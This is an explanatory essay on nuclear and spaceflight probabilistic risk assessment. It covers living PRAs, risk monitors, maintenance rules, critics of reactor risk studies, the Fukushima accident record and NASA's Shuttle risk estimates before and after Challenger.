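The IAEA's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) requires analysts to update a living PRA as necessary to match the plant's current design and operation. They must also be able to trace each part of it to information about the plant or, where there is none, to a documented assumption. The Reactor Safety Study would have failed the second requirement, since the Lewis Committee could not follow many of its calculations.

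An update can follow from new equipment or procedures, new failure data, a better understanding of how accidents develop, or an event at the plant that the model represents badly. The plant's staff report each change to the PRA team, which initially assesses its effect. If the change doesn't affect the model, the team only logs it. If the effect is small, the team keeps the change in the log until the next update, because several small changes may together make an update necessary. If the effect is large, the team schedules an update at once. The IAEA advised teams not to leave changes unassessed for more than a year, and to audit the process and formally amend the PRA every three years even if nothing important had happened.

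Keeping the model current takes fewer people than building it. The IAEA estimated that a first Level 1 PRA at full power would take 96 to 200 person-months. To keep the model up to date, a plant needs at least one dedicated engineer, who passes information to an outside team that maintains it. An owner that wants to do most of the work itself might employ four to seven specialists. The IAEA also wanted operators and maintenance staff to review the model while it was being developed, since they might otherwise dismiss it as something for regulators and researchers.

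People who did not work on a PRA should review it. The IAEA's 2024 guide describes the common practice of hiring an outside organisation, sometimes from another country. An outside review can still be needed after nearly two decades of regular use. The owner of the Borssele plant in the Netherlands had kept a living PRA of unusually wide scope since 1995, covering all three levels and both internal and external hazards. In *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update*, Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues (2014) describe the changes they made to it after an IAEA review mission.

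### The risk monitor at Heysham 2

An ordinary PRA gives a plant's average risk over a year, but on any given day some of the equipment may be out for maintenance. A risk monitor is a computer program that recalculates the risk for the equipment available. Staff enter what is out of service, and the program treats those components as failed and solves the model again. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a monitor should also track which systems are running and outside conditions, such as a storm that makes a loss of grid power more likely.

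The first risk monitors went into operation in 1988, and more than 110 were running by the end of 2003, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005). LRQA, a vendor in this market, says the first plant to have one in its control room was Heysham 2, a gas-cooled station on the Lancashire coast. It was called the Essential Systems Status Monitor.

Heysham 2 still depends on a risk monitor, now a program called ESOP. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, inspected its use in August 2022. ONR's *Heysham 2* (2022) describes operators using ESOP to check that the plant is within its operating rules, to plan maintenance, and to decide what to do when something breaks. In some cases, staff had used its results to justify moving repairs from the urgent category to the normal one, so the monitor helps determine how long the plant may run with broken equipment.

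The inspector found the staff experienced and the arrangements adequate, but the software had several known faults that users had to work around. ONR considered it essential to fix them in good time, because an ageing plant breaks down more often and its staff will consult the monitor more.

### One diesel out for repair

The invented plant with two diesel generators shows what a monitor calculates. Its CDF of 7 in 100,000 per year assumes that both machines are available whenever the grid fails. If the owner takes one apart for planned maintenance, only the other is left, with its 0.05 chance of failing:

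0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005 per year

The risk is now seven times higher, but only while the work lasts. To find what the job adds, the monitor multiplies the increase by the time. For seven days, that is

(0.0005 − 0.00007) × 7/365 ≈ 0.000008,

or an added probability of core damage of about 8 in a million.

The risk also depends on why the first diesel is out. If it broke down, the same cause may have disabled the second. A tenth of failures have a shared cause, so until somebody checks the second diesel, its chance of failing is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.045), or about 0.14. A monitor that only marks the first diesel as unavailable doesn't account for this.

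| State of the diesels | CDF (per year) | Added probability of core damage in seven days (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Both available | 0.00007 | – |
| One out for planned work | 0.0005 | 8 |
| One out after a breakdown, the other unchecked | 0.0014 | 26 |
| Both out | 0.01 | 190 |

Many owners sort such results into colours. A tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (2026), the American electricity industry's research body, gives examples of how to set the boundaries. A plant might enter yellow when the extra risk would add 1 in a million to the probability of core damage in seven days, and orange when it would do so in three. These boundaries correspond to increases in CDF of about 5 and 12 in 100,000 per year. Planned work on one diesel at the invented plant raises the CDF by 43 in 100,000 per year, which would add 1 in a million to the probability of core damage in about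 20 hours and puts the plant well past the orange boundary.

### The Maintenance Rule

American owners began using these calculations largely because of a maintenance rule that the NRC issued in July 1991 and that took effect five years later. The NRC (1997) explained that good maintenance keeps safety equipment reliable and also prevents failures of ordinary equipment that could start an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* described the goal as "if it ain't broke, don't break it". The rule did not specify how or how often to maintain equipment. Owners set performance standards for important equipment, and when something fell short, they had to set goals for it and monitor it until it improved.

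At first, owners did not have to assess the risk of taking equipment out of service. Inspectors found that owners had taken many combinations of equipment out of service for preventive maintenance without assessing the risk, and the NRC (1997) reported that some of these combinations had raised it significantly. The agency therefore made the assessment compulsory in 1999. The NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* quotes the added paragraph, which requires an owner to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before starting maintenance. Part 53 contains the same duty in *10 C.F.R. § 53.715* and also requires owners to balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time it keeps equipment out of use.

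Owners can sometimes meet this duty without calculating the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) allows them to assess it with a PRA, a qualitative judgement about the plant's main safety functions, or a mixture of the two. If only one item is out of service, and for no longer than permitted, the owner need consider only unusual outside conditions, such as severe weather or an unstable grid. The owner of the invented plant could therefore take one diesel out of service on a calm day without calculating anything, even though the risk would rise sevenfold.

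NRC inspectors can check an assessment afterwards. Under a procedure from April 2026, the NRC judges how serious a faulty assessment was by the added probability of core damage, which depends partly on how long the equipment was out of service. A mistake counts as minor if correcting it would not have put the plant in a higher risk category or required further precautions, so the boundaries between the colour categories affect enforcement as well as planning.

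### Risk-informed completion times

The permitted time comes from the plant's technical specifications, the part of its licence that lists which equipment must work. They give each item a completion time, within which the owner must repair it or take another step, often shutting down the reactor. Engineers originally set these times by judgement, as the NRC acknowledges. The times are fixed, so they don't change when several other things in the plant are also broken.

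In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute issued a method for calculating the allowed repair time from the state of the plant, and the NRC has a model evaluation for approving its use at individual plants. A draft of the method calls it a logical extension of the Maintenance Rule guidance. Suppose the invented plant's owner may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. With one diesel generator out, the owner would have about eight and a half days to repair it. If bad weather made a loss of grid power three times as likely, the time would drop to about two and a half days.

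With both diesels out, the same calculation would still allow almost nine hours, although the plant would have no backup power. A low probability of losing the grid during those nine hours is a poor substitute for a second layer of protection. According to a letter from the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force, most of the NRC's objections at a December 2016 meeting between the two concerned cases like this, where calculated times would be used after every train of a required system had failed. The NRC completed its evaluation of a revised programme in December 2023, according to the task force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024).

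### Did the plants run better?

American reactors produced about 55 per cent of their maximum possible output in the early 1980s and later nearly 90 per cent. Sudden shutdowns, once expected a few times a year at each plant, fell by about three quarters. These figures come from actual operation, so they are firmer evidence than any calculated CDF. The fall in shutdowns also matters for safety because each one is an initiating event.

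It is harder to say how much PRA contributed to this improvement. It probably helped most with planned outages, by giving owners grounds to do work at full power that they would otherwise have saved for a refuelling shutdown. But if that had cut 20 days from a refuelling shutdown every 18 months (an invented figure), it would explain less than 4 of the 35 percentage points. Unless the savings were much larger, most of the improvement had other causes. The industry dates its campaign for better maintenance to 1982, six years before the first risk monitors. Even under the Maintenance Rule, owners could choose the important equipment without a PRA, as long as their method was systematic. Inspections reported in 1997 also suggest that many owners had been doing maintenance at power without assessing the risk, so being allowed to do the work may have mattered more than calculating its risk.

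The effect of a monitor also depends on the rules a plant operates under. Swedish requirements restrict almost all maintenance at Ringhals 3 and 4 to shutdowns, so the staff there wanted a monitor mainly to plan shutdowns better.

Higher output does not necessarily mean lower risk. Moving a repair from a shutdown to full power removes protection while the reactor is running but restores it during the shutdown, which carried a surprisingly large share of the risk at Vogtle. The owner needs a PRA that covers both full power and shutdown to find out which time is safer for the repair.

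### How a monitor can mislead

A monitor is only as current as the model it uses. Sizewell B had used a program for planning outages since the mid-1990s, but the program was not directly connected to the plant's living PRA. LRQA says that staff had to transfer changes by hand and found it increasingly difficult to keep the two models aligned. LRQA had a commercial interest in the program's replacement, but the problem is predictable, because an owner can pay for a careful update of the PRA while the people planning the next day's work still use the old version.

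Staff can also use a monitor in plant states that its model does not cover. At Heysham 2, ONR found discrepancies between the states in which the station relied on ESOP and those that the underlying PRA covered. It raised a formal issue but rated the station's compliance adequate overall.

Some models are good enough for calculating a plant's total yearly risk but not for a risk monitor. In a plant with three steam generators, analysts often save effort by assuming that tubes always rupture in the same one and giving it three times its real frequency of ruptures. This produces the right total, but a monitor built on the model will overstate the risk of working on equipment needed after a rupture in that generator and understate it for equivalent work on the other two. The IAEA therefore recommends that a model for a risk monitor include initiating events in every place where they can occur.

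Leaving out fires can hide a difference between two diesels that look identical. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a fire at the invented plant cuts off grid power and destroys the cables of diesel B, while a barrier protects those of diesel A. With A out for repair, such a fire leaves no backup power, and the true CDF is 7 in 10,000. With B out, it is 5.1 in 10,000. A monitor without fires shows 5 in 10,000 both times, so the planner has no reason to take more care over A. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns owners about this kind of difference, but its guideline lets any plant treat fire purely qualitatively, however good its fire analysis is. Owners generally need not consider earthquakes at all.

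Small increases can also add up unnoticed. If the owner of the invented plant limits each job on a diesel to 20 hours, every job adds slightly less than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. One such job a month on each diesel adds about 24 in a million over the year, a third of the plant's original CDF, though no single job crosses the threshold. The Electric Power Research Institute recommends watching running totals as well as the risk at each moment. A running total would reveal the combined effect of the monthly jobs, but it would leave out any risk that the monitor does not calculate.

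## Critics of reactor risk assessment and the replies

By 2000, American plant owners were using PRAs to schedule maintenance and to ask the NRC for looser requirements, so an error in a model could change how a plant ran. That August, David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized the studies in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). He wanted the NRC to set minimum standards for PRAs before using them to relax any more requirements.

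The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned him in public on 5 October. Six days later it sent its reply, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000), to the NRC's chairman. The hearing transcript, *476th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2000), shows both sides conceding more than they did in print.

### Human error

Lochbaum charged that PRAs assume workers will make few serious mistakes. He cited an analysis of 20 recent events at nuclear plants by a government laboratory in Idaho. PRAs attributed 5 to 8 per cent of risk to human performance, but its average contribution in these events was over 90 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable, because something had already gone wrong in the 20 events. The laboratory provided stronger evidence when it found that the PRAs omitted most of the human failings that mattered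 in these events, such as mistakes that go unnoticed until something else breaks.

He also described an analysis of the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F, the limit in the plant's licence. Two engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments to measure its temperature, but the NRC kept the assumption. Lochbaum estimated that the assumption lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10.

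The committee called the general charge false. It said PRA had drawn attention to human error in the first place, and that many experts thought operators deserved more credit than PRAs gave them. It accepted that some Individual Plant Examinations had been very optimistic, but said NRC reviewers had spotted this immediately. That claim is hard to reconcile with the NRC's review of those studies, in which the agency could not readily explain why some owners' estimates were so much lower than others.

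### Ageing and design faults

Equipment tends to fail more often when it is new and when it is wearing out. Most PRAs use the low, constant failure rate of the period in between, as the NRC told its managers in a 1998 training course. Lochbaum illustrated the danger of ignoring wear with a pipe at the Surry plant that had worn thin and burst in 1986, killing four workers.

The committee agreed that PRAs generally leave out ageing, but thought this acceptable as long as inspections and repairs kept failure rates near the assumed values. It said experience showed that they did. Seventeen months later, workers found the hole in the vessel head at Davis-Besse. Inspections there had not controlled ageing as the committee expected, though one plant does not disprove a claim about the whole industry.

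Lochbaum was wrong to say that PRAs treat reactor vessels as unbreakable. The committee replied that vessels fail at a rate well below 5 in a million per year and add a negligible amount to the total core damage frequency. Whether 5 in a million is negligible depends on the plant, since it is small compared with the frequency NUREG-1150 gave for Surry but higher than the one it gave for Peach Bottom.

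The committee's answer was weaker on design faults. Owners had reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day, while PRAs assumed there were none. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's head of research, had confirmed this in 1999. He argued that probability does not apply to design faults, which he called blunders, because a plant either has one or does not. But if probability measures what people know, as Kaplan and Garrick held, it applies well to uncertainty about whether a plant has a design fault.

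The committee objected that a bare count of errors is misleading. According to a recent NRC study, about 8 per cent of design problems in 1990 had some significance for safety, and only about 1 per cent in 1998. The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, added at the hearing that no analysis could reveal a fault that nobody had discovered. Lochbaum replied that the NRC kept databases of equipment failures and human errors but seemed to have none for design faults. His argument was the stronger one, because an analyst can estimate how often design faults turn up without knowing which components have them.

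One of his examples was the backup system that shuts down a boiling water reactor if the control rods fail. Susquehanna's owner put its chance of failing at 1 in 16,666. With two reactors tested monthly, that would mean about one failure every 700 years, but in January 1998 the owner reported that both pumps at one reactor were inoperable. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, the same kind of system had been useless for at least 13 years before anyone noticed. "Inoperable" can simply mean that equipment fell short of its licence requirements, so the Susquehanna report is weaker evidence than the one from Big Rock Point.

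### Consequences and public access

Lochbaum wrote that the plant studies were not risk assessments because they left out the consequences of accidents. The committee rejected this, pointing to NUREG-1150 and other PRAs that had calculated consequences. The two sides were talking about different documents, since few of the studies that owners had sent to the NRC went as far as Level 3. The committee defended CDF and LERF as good enough for most decisions about plant changes, but hoped that every plant would eventually have a full Level 3 PRA.

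Lochbaum used the CRAC-II worst cases from 1982 to supply the missing consequences. He assumed that the NRC's safety goal allowed reactors to cause about 95 deaths a year, a thousandth of all accidental deaths in the United States in 1997. He then calculated that the goal would permit an accident that killed 100,000 people about once in 1,000 years. But the goal limits the risk to an average person living near a plant, so the figure of 95 deaths does not follow from it.

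Lochbaum had been able to see only the owners' outdated reports from the early 1990s, and the committee fully accepted his complaint about access. It warned that people might not trust decisions based on analyses they could not see, but did not say how to solve the problem. Powers worried that putting a PRA on the public record would freeze a model that was meant to change with the plant. Lochbaum said he would settle for public standards and public evidence that the NRC had checked each PRA against them.

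### Similar plants, different numbers

The committee also agreed that PRAs needed quality standards, but complained that Lochbaum had not mentioned the engineering societies already writing them. It disagreed with him about what his comparisons of similar plants showed. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas had the same standard design, but according to their owners' studies, a flood in the same electrical room was ten times as likely to damage the core at Callaway as at Wolf Creek. The committee replied that sister plants often differ in equipment and procedures.

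This may explain some of the differences, but probably not that one. Richard Barrett, who ran the NRC's PRA branch, told the hearing that the two plants' results had since become very similar because their owners had compared their analyses. He saw this as a sign that peer review was working. The convergence also suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysts.

Lochbaum brought charts from the NRC's own research to the hearing. Every plant study shown had used a higher reliability for the high-pressure pumps in boiling water reactors than the operating record supported. Seven of about 30 studies gave uncertainty ranges for another cooling system that did not overlap with the ranges from experience. Nobody could explain the bias. Lochbaum suspected that owners and the NRC counted failures differently, and Barrett doubted that one of the charts was representative. George Apostolakis,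 the committee's vice-chairman, noted that PRAs had sometimes overestimated how often accidents begin. In its letter, the committee said only that the plant studies' estimates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than experience, which does not convey how one-sided these charts were.

In a follow-up, Lochbaum (2017) compared the risks that the industry and the NRC had calculated for the same events. The industry's figure averaged 12.7 per cent of the NRC's for ten serious violations since 2000 and 11.8 per cent for the ten most significant events of 1969 to 1979, so he concluded that the gap had barely narrowed. But the earlier ten included Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100 per cent because it had happened. Without it, the industry's earlier average was only about 2 per cent of the NRC's, so the gap had shrunk from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold.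 The remaining gap was still large and favoured the owners, though the comparison cannot show which side's estimates were more accurate.

The committee firmly rejected Lochbaum's main demand, that the NRC stop using PRAs to decide what was acceptable until it had fixed all these problems. Apostolakis argued that the right question was whether regulators made better decisions with a PRA than without one. The older rules were no better at finding hidden design faults. Lochbaum agreed, and said that PRAs had made plants safer overall. Asked whether the NRC had ever made a wrong decision because of a bad PRA, he said he had not looked for examples. The Davis-Besse decision, made a year later, is a good example.

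### Arguments that better PRAs would not answer

Lochbaum wanted PRAs improved. Several social scientists and philosophers have raised objections that would apply even to a well-made one.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that serious accidents are bound to happen. In such a system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene, and failures can combine in ways that analysts cannot list in advance. Downer (2013) explains in *Disowning Fukushima* that a system with billions of possible billion-to-one accidents will have one from time to time.

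PRAs do add up rare combinations, however. Powers told Lochbaum that an average analysis in NUREG-1150 had about three million sequences. Perrow's argument therefore has to rest on the sequences that PRAs leave out, and the arithmetic does not show how likely those are. The advisory committee thought PRAs were unlikely to have missed a major contributor to risk, because so many different teams had done them by then. The Lewis Committee had been divided on this question in 1978.

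Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, argued that experts' apparently technical calculations contain assumptions about how people and institutions behave. Downer quotes his account of Three Mile Island, in which the operators responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information. In Wynne's view, anyone who says better operators would have prevented the accident is assuming that somebody could have complete knowledge of the reactor. The Susquehanna fuel pool fits his argument well, because the analysts treated a rule in the licence as a description of what workers would do.

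The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that risk assessors present value judgements as technical ones. The choice of what to measure can be a value judgement. Stephen Hanauer, who had helped to plan the Reactor Safety Study, observed in 1975 that people see a catastrophe that kills 1,000 as far worse than 1,000 fatal car crashes. An average number of deaths ignores that difference, and failure data cannot show whether it should. This objection means that experts cannot decide on technical grounds alone that a plant is safe enough, though it does not make any calculated CDF wrong.

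### Fukushima and the accident record

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan cut grid power to Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded the site, which stood about 10 metres above the sea, and disabled most of the backup generators. Japanese reactor owners had done PRAs mainly for accidents that start inside a plant, and those for Fukushima Daiichi did not cover flooding by a tsunami, although experts had repeatedly warned of that danger.

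Critics saw the accident as further evidence that the calculated frequencies were far too low. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), an essay by Downer, says that even rudimentary calculations show accidents happening far more often than official assessments predicted. The size of the gap depends on which prediction one tests. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with three major core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If every reactor had the same accident frequency, the chance of seeing at least three would be:

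| Assumed frequency per reactor | Where the figure comes from | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 years | Often quoted before 2011 | 0.14 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 20,000 years | Reactor Safety Study | 0.7 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 years | International target for existing plants | 1.4 | 17% |
| 1 in 8,000 years | Vogtle, all hazards at full power | 1.75 | 26% |

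The record is strong evidence against the first figure as an average for the world's reactors. It is quite consistent with the last, which comes from the PRA with the widest scope. Counting Fukushima as three meltdowns would make the record look worse, but the three were not independent because they shared a cause. The record also covers very different designs, so it cannot show that any particular plant's PRA is wrong.

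### Explaining accidents away

Downer wanted to know why people still trusted the calculations after Fukushima. He found four defences in what officials, experts and journalists said:

| Defence | Example | Downer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment did not fail | The American Nuclear Society said the plant could be considered a success, given a disaster beyond its design basis | Choosing the design basis is part of the assessment |
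| The failure says little about other plants | Commentators blamed an old reactor design and Japanese regulators | American authorities had approved the same design, which was still in use at 23 US plants |
| People broke the rules | Investigators blamed errors and misconduct by the owner and regulators | People always break some rules, so an assessment must allow for it |
| Experts have fixed the mistake | The NRC began to revise how it assessed flooding | Nobody can know how many mistakes remain |

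The second defence has a poor record. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the type of reactor used at Chernobyl made an accident like Three Mile Island "practically impossible". After one of the Chernobyl reactors exploded three years later, Western officials called the disaster a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

Downer accepts that each defence can be partly true. This makes his pattern hard to use as evidence, because a regulator that had really learned from an accident would also say that it had found and fixed the problem. Checking what changed is more useful. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to adopt its post-Fukushima requirements, and its chairman voted against the decision for that reason. But after Fukushima, American reactor owners bought the FLEX equipment that helped lower the risk estimates for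 Vogtle.

Downer also exaggerates how much regulators rely on PRA when he says that it drives almost every regulatory decision. Regulatory Guide 1.174 makes it one consideration among several. He is more convincing about what the public hears about reactor risk. An NRC guide from 2004 advised staff not to tell people "I cannot guarantee". The French manufacturer Areva calculated that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years, and called the probability of a core melt "infinitesimal".

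### Poor practice or a failed method

Defenders of PRA reply that Fukushima shows the danger of leaving out a known hazard and is not evidence that the method fails when analysts include it. Garrick said in 2018 that the main criticism of risk assessments was that they were incomplete, but that "we just choose not to do them" more completely, too often because regulations did not require it. He wanted PRAs to treat external events together with all other causes, and to model how operators would recover from an accident. He noted that Fukushima's Unit 1 lost cooling because people had not fully understood how certain valves would behave under degraded conditions.

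This reply is right about the tsunami. Analysts could have included it in an event tree, and even a rough estimate might have persuaded the owner to protect the generators. That supports using PRA to look for weaknesses. It gives much less support to the overall risk estimate, because someone told that a plant's CDF is 1 in 100,000 needs to know what the analysts actually included, not what they could have included. And if defenders blame poor practice after every accident, no accident can count against the method.

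The best-documented failures described so far support Wynne more than Perrow. In several of them, somebody had recognised the main hazard beforehand. The German analysts had identified the stuck relief valve, French engineers had found boric acid corrosion, and Japanese experts had warned about tsunamis, but the people responsible for the plants had not acted on what others knew. Hindsight makes such warnings easier to find, and investigators seldom count the warnings that no accident followed. Even so, these cases suggest that analysts could close some of the most dangerous gaps in a PRA by asking who has already raised a concern and why the model leaves it out.

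## NASA and the Space Shuttle, before and after two accidents

NASA was losing interest in fault trees when the Reactor Safety Study team adopted them in 1972. NASA returned to calculating probabilities only after it had lost a Space Shuttle and its crew. The Shuttle flew 135 times and had two fatal accidents, so its record tests risk estimates faster than that of any single reactor design.

### The Apollo estimate

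The usual explanation for NASA's dislike of numerical risk estimates is a calculation made for the Apollo moon programme. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA estimated the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then landed six crews on the moon and lost nobody in space, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967.

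The evidence for this story is thin. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, took it from a magazine article that Bell and Esch published in 1989, about two decades after the events. He also quotes a different estimate, from a book published in 2000, that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned, which is about a 1 in 11 chance of survival. Both figures could be right, since a mission can fail without killing its crew, but Jones does not say who calculated either of them or when. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (2002) introduces the story with "Legend has it" and mentions only a calculation "of some sort".

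There is better evidence that NASA had turned away from probabilities before Challenger. In *Lessons from NASA*, written at the agency's headquarters in the year of the first Shuttle flight, Williams (1981) said that NASA used an engineering approach to reliability "in place of a statistical approach". He explained that traditional tools such as life testing, in which engineers run many copies of a part until they fail, were unsuitable for spacecraft. NASA may also have been reacting to a frightening estimate.

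Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain how the Apollo estimates could have come out so low. Analysts who were unsure how often a subsystem would fail used a deliberately cautious value, and then combined the cautious values as if they were best estimates. Suppose a mission depends on 100 subsystems, and each really has a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing. The chance that all of them work is 97 per cent. If the analyst enters 3 in 100 for each, to be safe, the result is

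0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5 per cent. Each input is wrong by a factor of 100, and the result would persuade almost anybody to cancel the mission. When flights went well, the method lost credibility along with the numbers.

### Failures ranked by severity

NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes the method. Engineers listed the ways each item of Shuttle hardware could fail and worked out the worst effect of each failure. An item was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill someone, and 1R if it had a backup. It was Criticality 2 if its failure could end the mission.

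NASA put the most serious items on a Critical Items List. Its policy was not to fly with such items, so each one needed a waiver and a written rationale for keeping it. The council's committee found that engineers used the rationales to justify the existing design and made little effort to find ways to eliminate the failures.

This analysis can reveal unnoticed weak points, and a PRA needs much of the same information. But the categories don't reflect how likely a failure is. Suppose a single bracket has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking on a flight, and two backup pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, with a tenth of their failures sharing a cause. The chance of losing both pumps is about 1 in 900. The bracket is Criticality 1 and the pumps are only 1R, although losing both pumps is about a thousand times more likely than the bracket breaking.

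After Challenger, NASA reviewed the whole analysis, and the list of critical items grew from 2,369 to 4,686. Managers still had no way to tell which to fix first.

### One in 100,000

On 28 January 1986, during the 25th Shuttle flight, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint between two segments of Challenger's right-hand booster. A flame escaped through the joint and reached the external fuel tank, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. All seven people aboard died.

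In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher probabilities coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

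Estimates for individual parts varied just as widely:

| Part | Basis or source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|---|
| One solid-fuel booster | Record of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets | 1 in 25 |
| One solid-fuel booster | The same record, allowing for early design faults | 1 in 50 |
| One solid-fuel booster | Safety analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center | 1 in 100,000 |
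| Main engines | Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Main engines | Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Main engines | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engines | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The figures in the first two rows came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had to consider what would happen if a rocket went out of control. Feynman thought that great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

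NASA had seen figures like Ullian's before. It had to study launch accidents because a Shuttle was due to carry the Galileo spacecraft, which contained plutonium. According to Jones, again relying on Bell and Esch, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this rate aside and assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". A review for the Air Force criticized the study for collecting failure data and then disregarding them, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon likewise report that NASA required analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, including the 1 in 100,000 estimate for booster failure, which was not based on any formal analysis.

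NASA argued in 1985 that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply to the Shuttle, whose probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Challenger's loss was strong evidence against the managers' figure. If that figure had been right, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 22 per cent, and at 1 in 25, the figure for two mature boosters, 64 per cent. One accident was not enough to tell which of the last two figures was closer to the truth. The engineers' figure was also rough, and Feynman had gathered it partly from interviews.

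### Safety factors and near misses

The managers also misread the evidence from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several of them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and a test had shown that a ring would not fail until it was cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others.

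Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its rules for the main engines. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two test engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. He saw no such decline in standards for the flight software, which a separate group tested as a suspicious customer would.

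He also made his own estimate for the engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period, so many of the early faults had probably been fixed. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this means about one such failure per engine every 500 missions. The Shuttle has three engines but can abort on two, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum risk that the engines posed to the whole vehicle, before counting faults that engineers knew about but had not solved.

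This calculation is crude, but its assumptions are clear, and it uses failures that did not destroy anything. Stanley Kaplan later extended the idea. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that he applied Bayes' theorem to the Shuttle's near misses from before the Challenger accident and found that they could have indicated a much higher probability of failure than NASA had estimated.

### The push for quantitative methods

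The presidential commission recommended that the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, audit NASA's safety review. The council's committee worked for 14 months under Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general. John Garrick, who had developed the triplet definition of risk with Kaplan, was a member for the first five months. In its report of January 1988, the committee urged NASA to build on its mostly qualitative methods and create an integrated programme with quantitative measures of risk. It found that NASA had based its earlier figures almost entirely on subjective judgement, even where test data were available.

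An appendix on PRA adopted the triplet definition and proposed a risk model that NASA would update throughout a project. The appendix also distinguished confidence based on evidence from confidence based on belief in one's own competence. Another appendix suggested starting an estimate of booster failure with the record of mature rockets, 1 in 50 for one motor and 1 in 25 for two, and then considering how the Shuttle's design differed. This was essentially Ullian's method, which NASA had rejected three years earlier.

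Many people at NASA still resisted PRA because they thought a full analysis was too expensive and preferred to spend the money on strengthening the Shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply that without some measure of risk, nobody knows which part to strengthen. Others distrusted Bayesian probability as subjective, though the Shuttle had flown too few times to supply a large body of data to use instead.

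NASA began with two trial studies. One, finished in December 1987, covered the auxiliary power units, which burn hydrazine to drive the Shuttle's hydraulics. The other, in 1988, covered the system that pressurises the main engines' propellant. The studies found that a few entries on the Critical Items List accounted for most of the risk, and that NASA's earlier analyses had missed several important scenarios. Items below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the risk. The study of the power units also showed that a spare unit could do harm, because it added another place for hydrazine to leak and catch fire.

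A study of the whole ascent followed in April 1989 because the Galileo spacecraft would carry plutonium. The study's median estimate of the chance of a Shuttle failure was 1 in 78. In 1995 contractors completed the first PRA of an entire mission, using methods similar to those for reactors. They estimated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, but left out some components and external hazards to save money.

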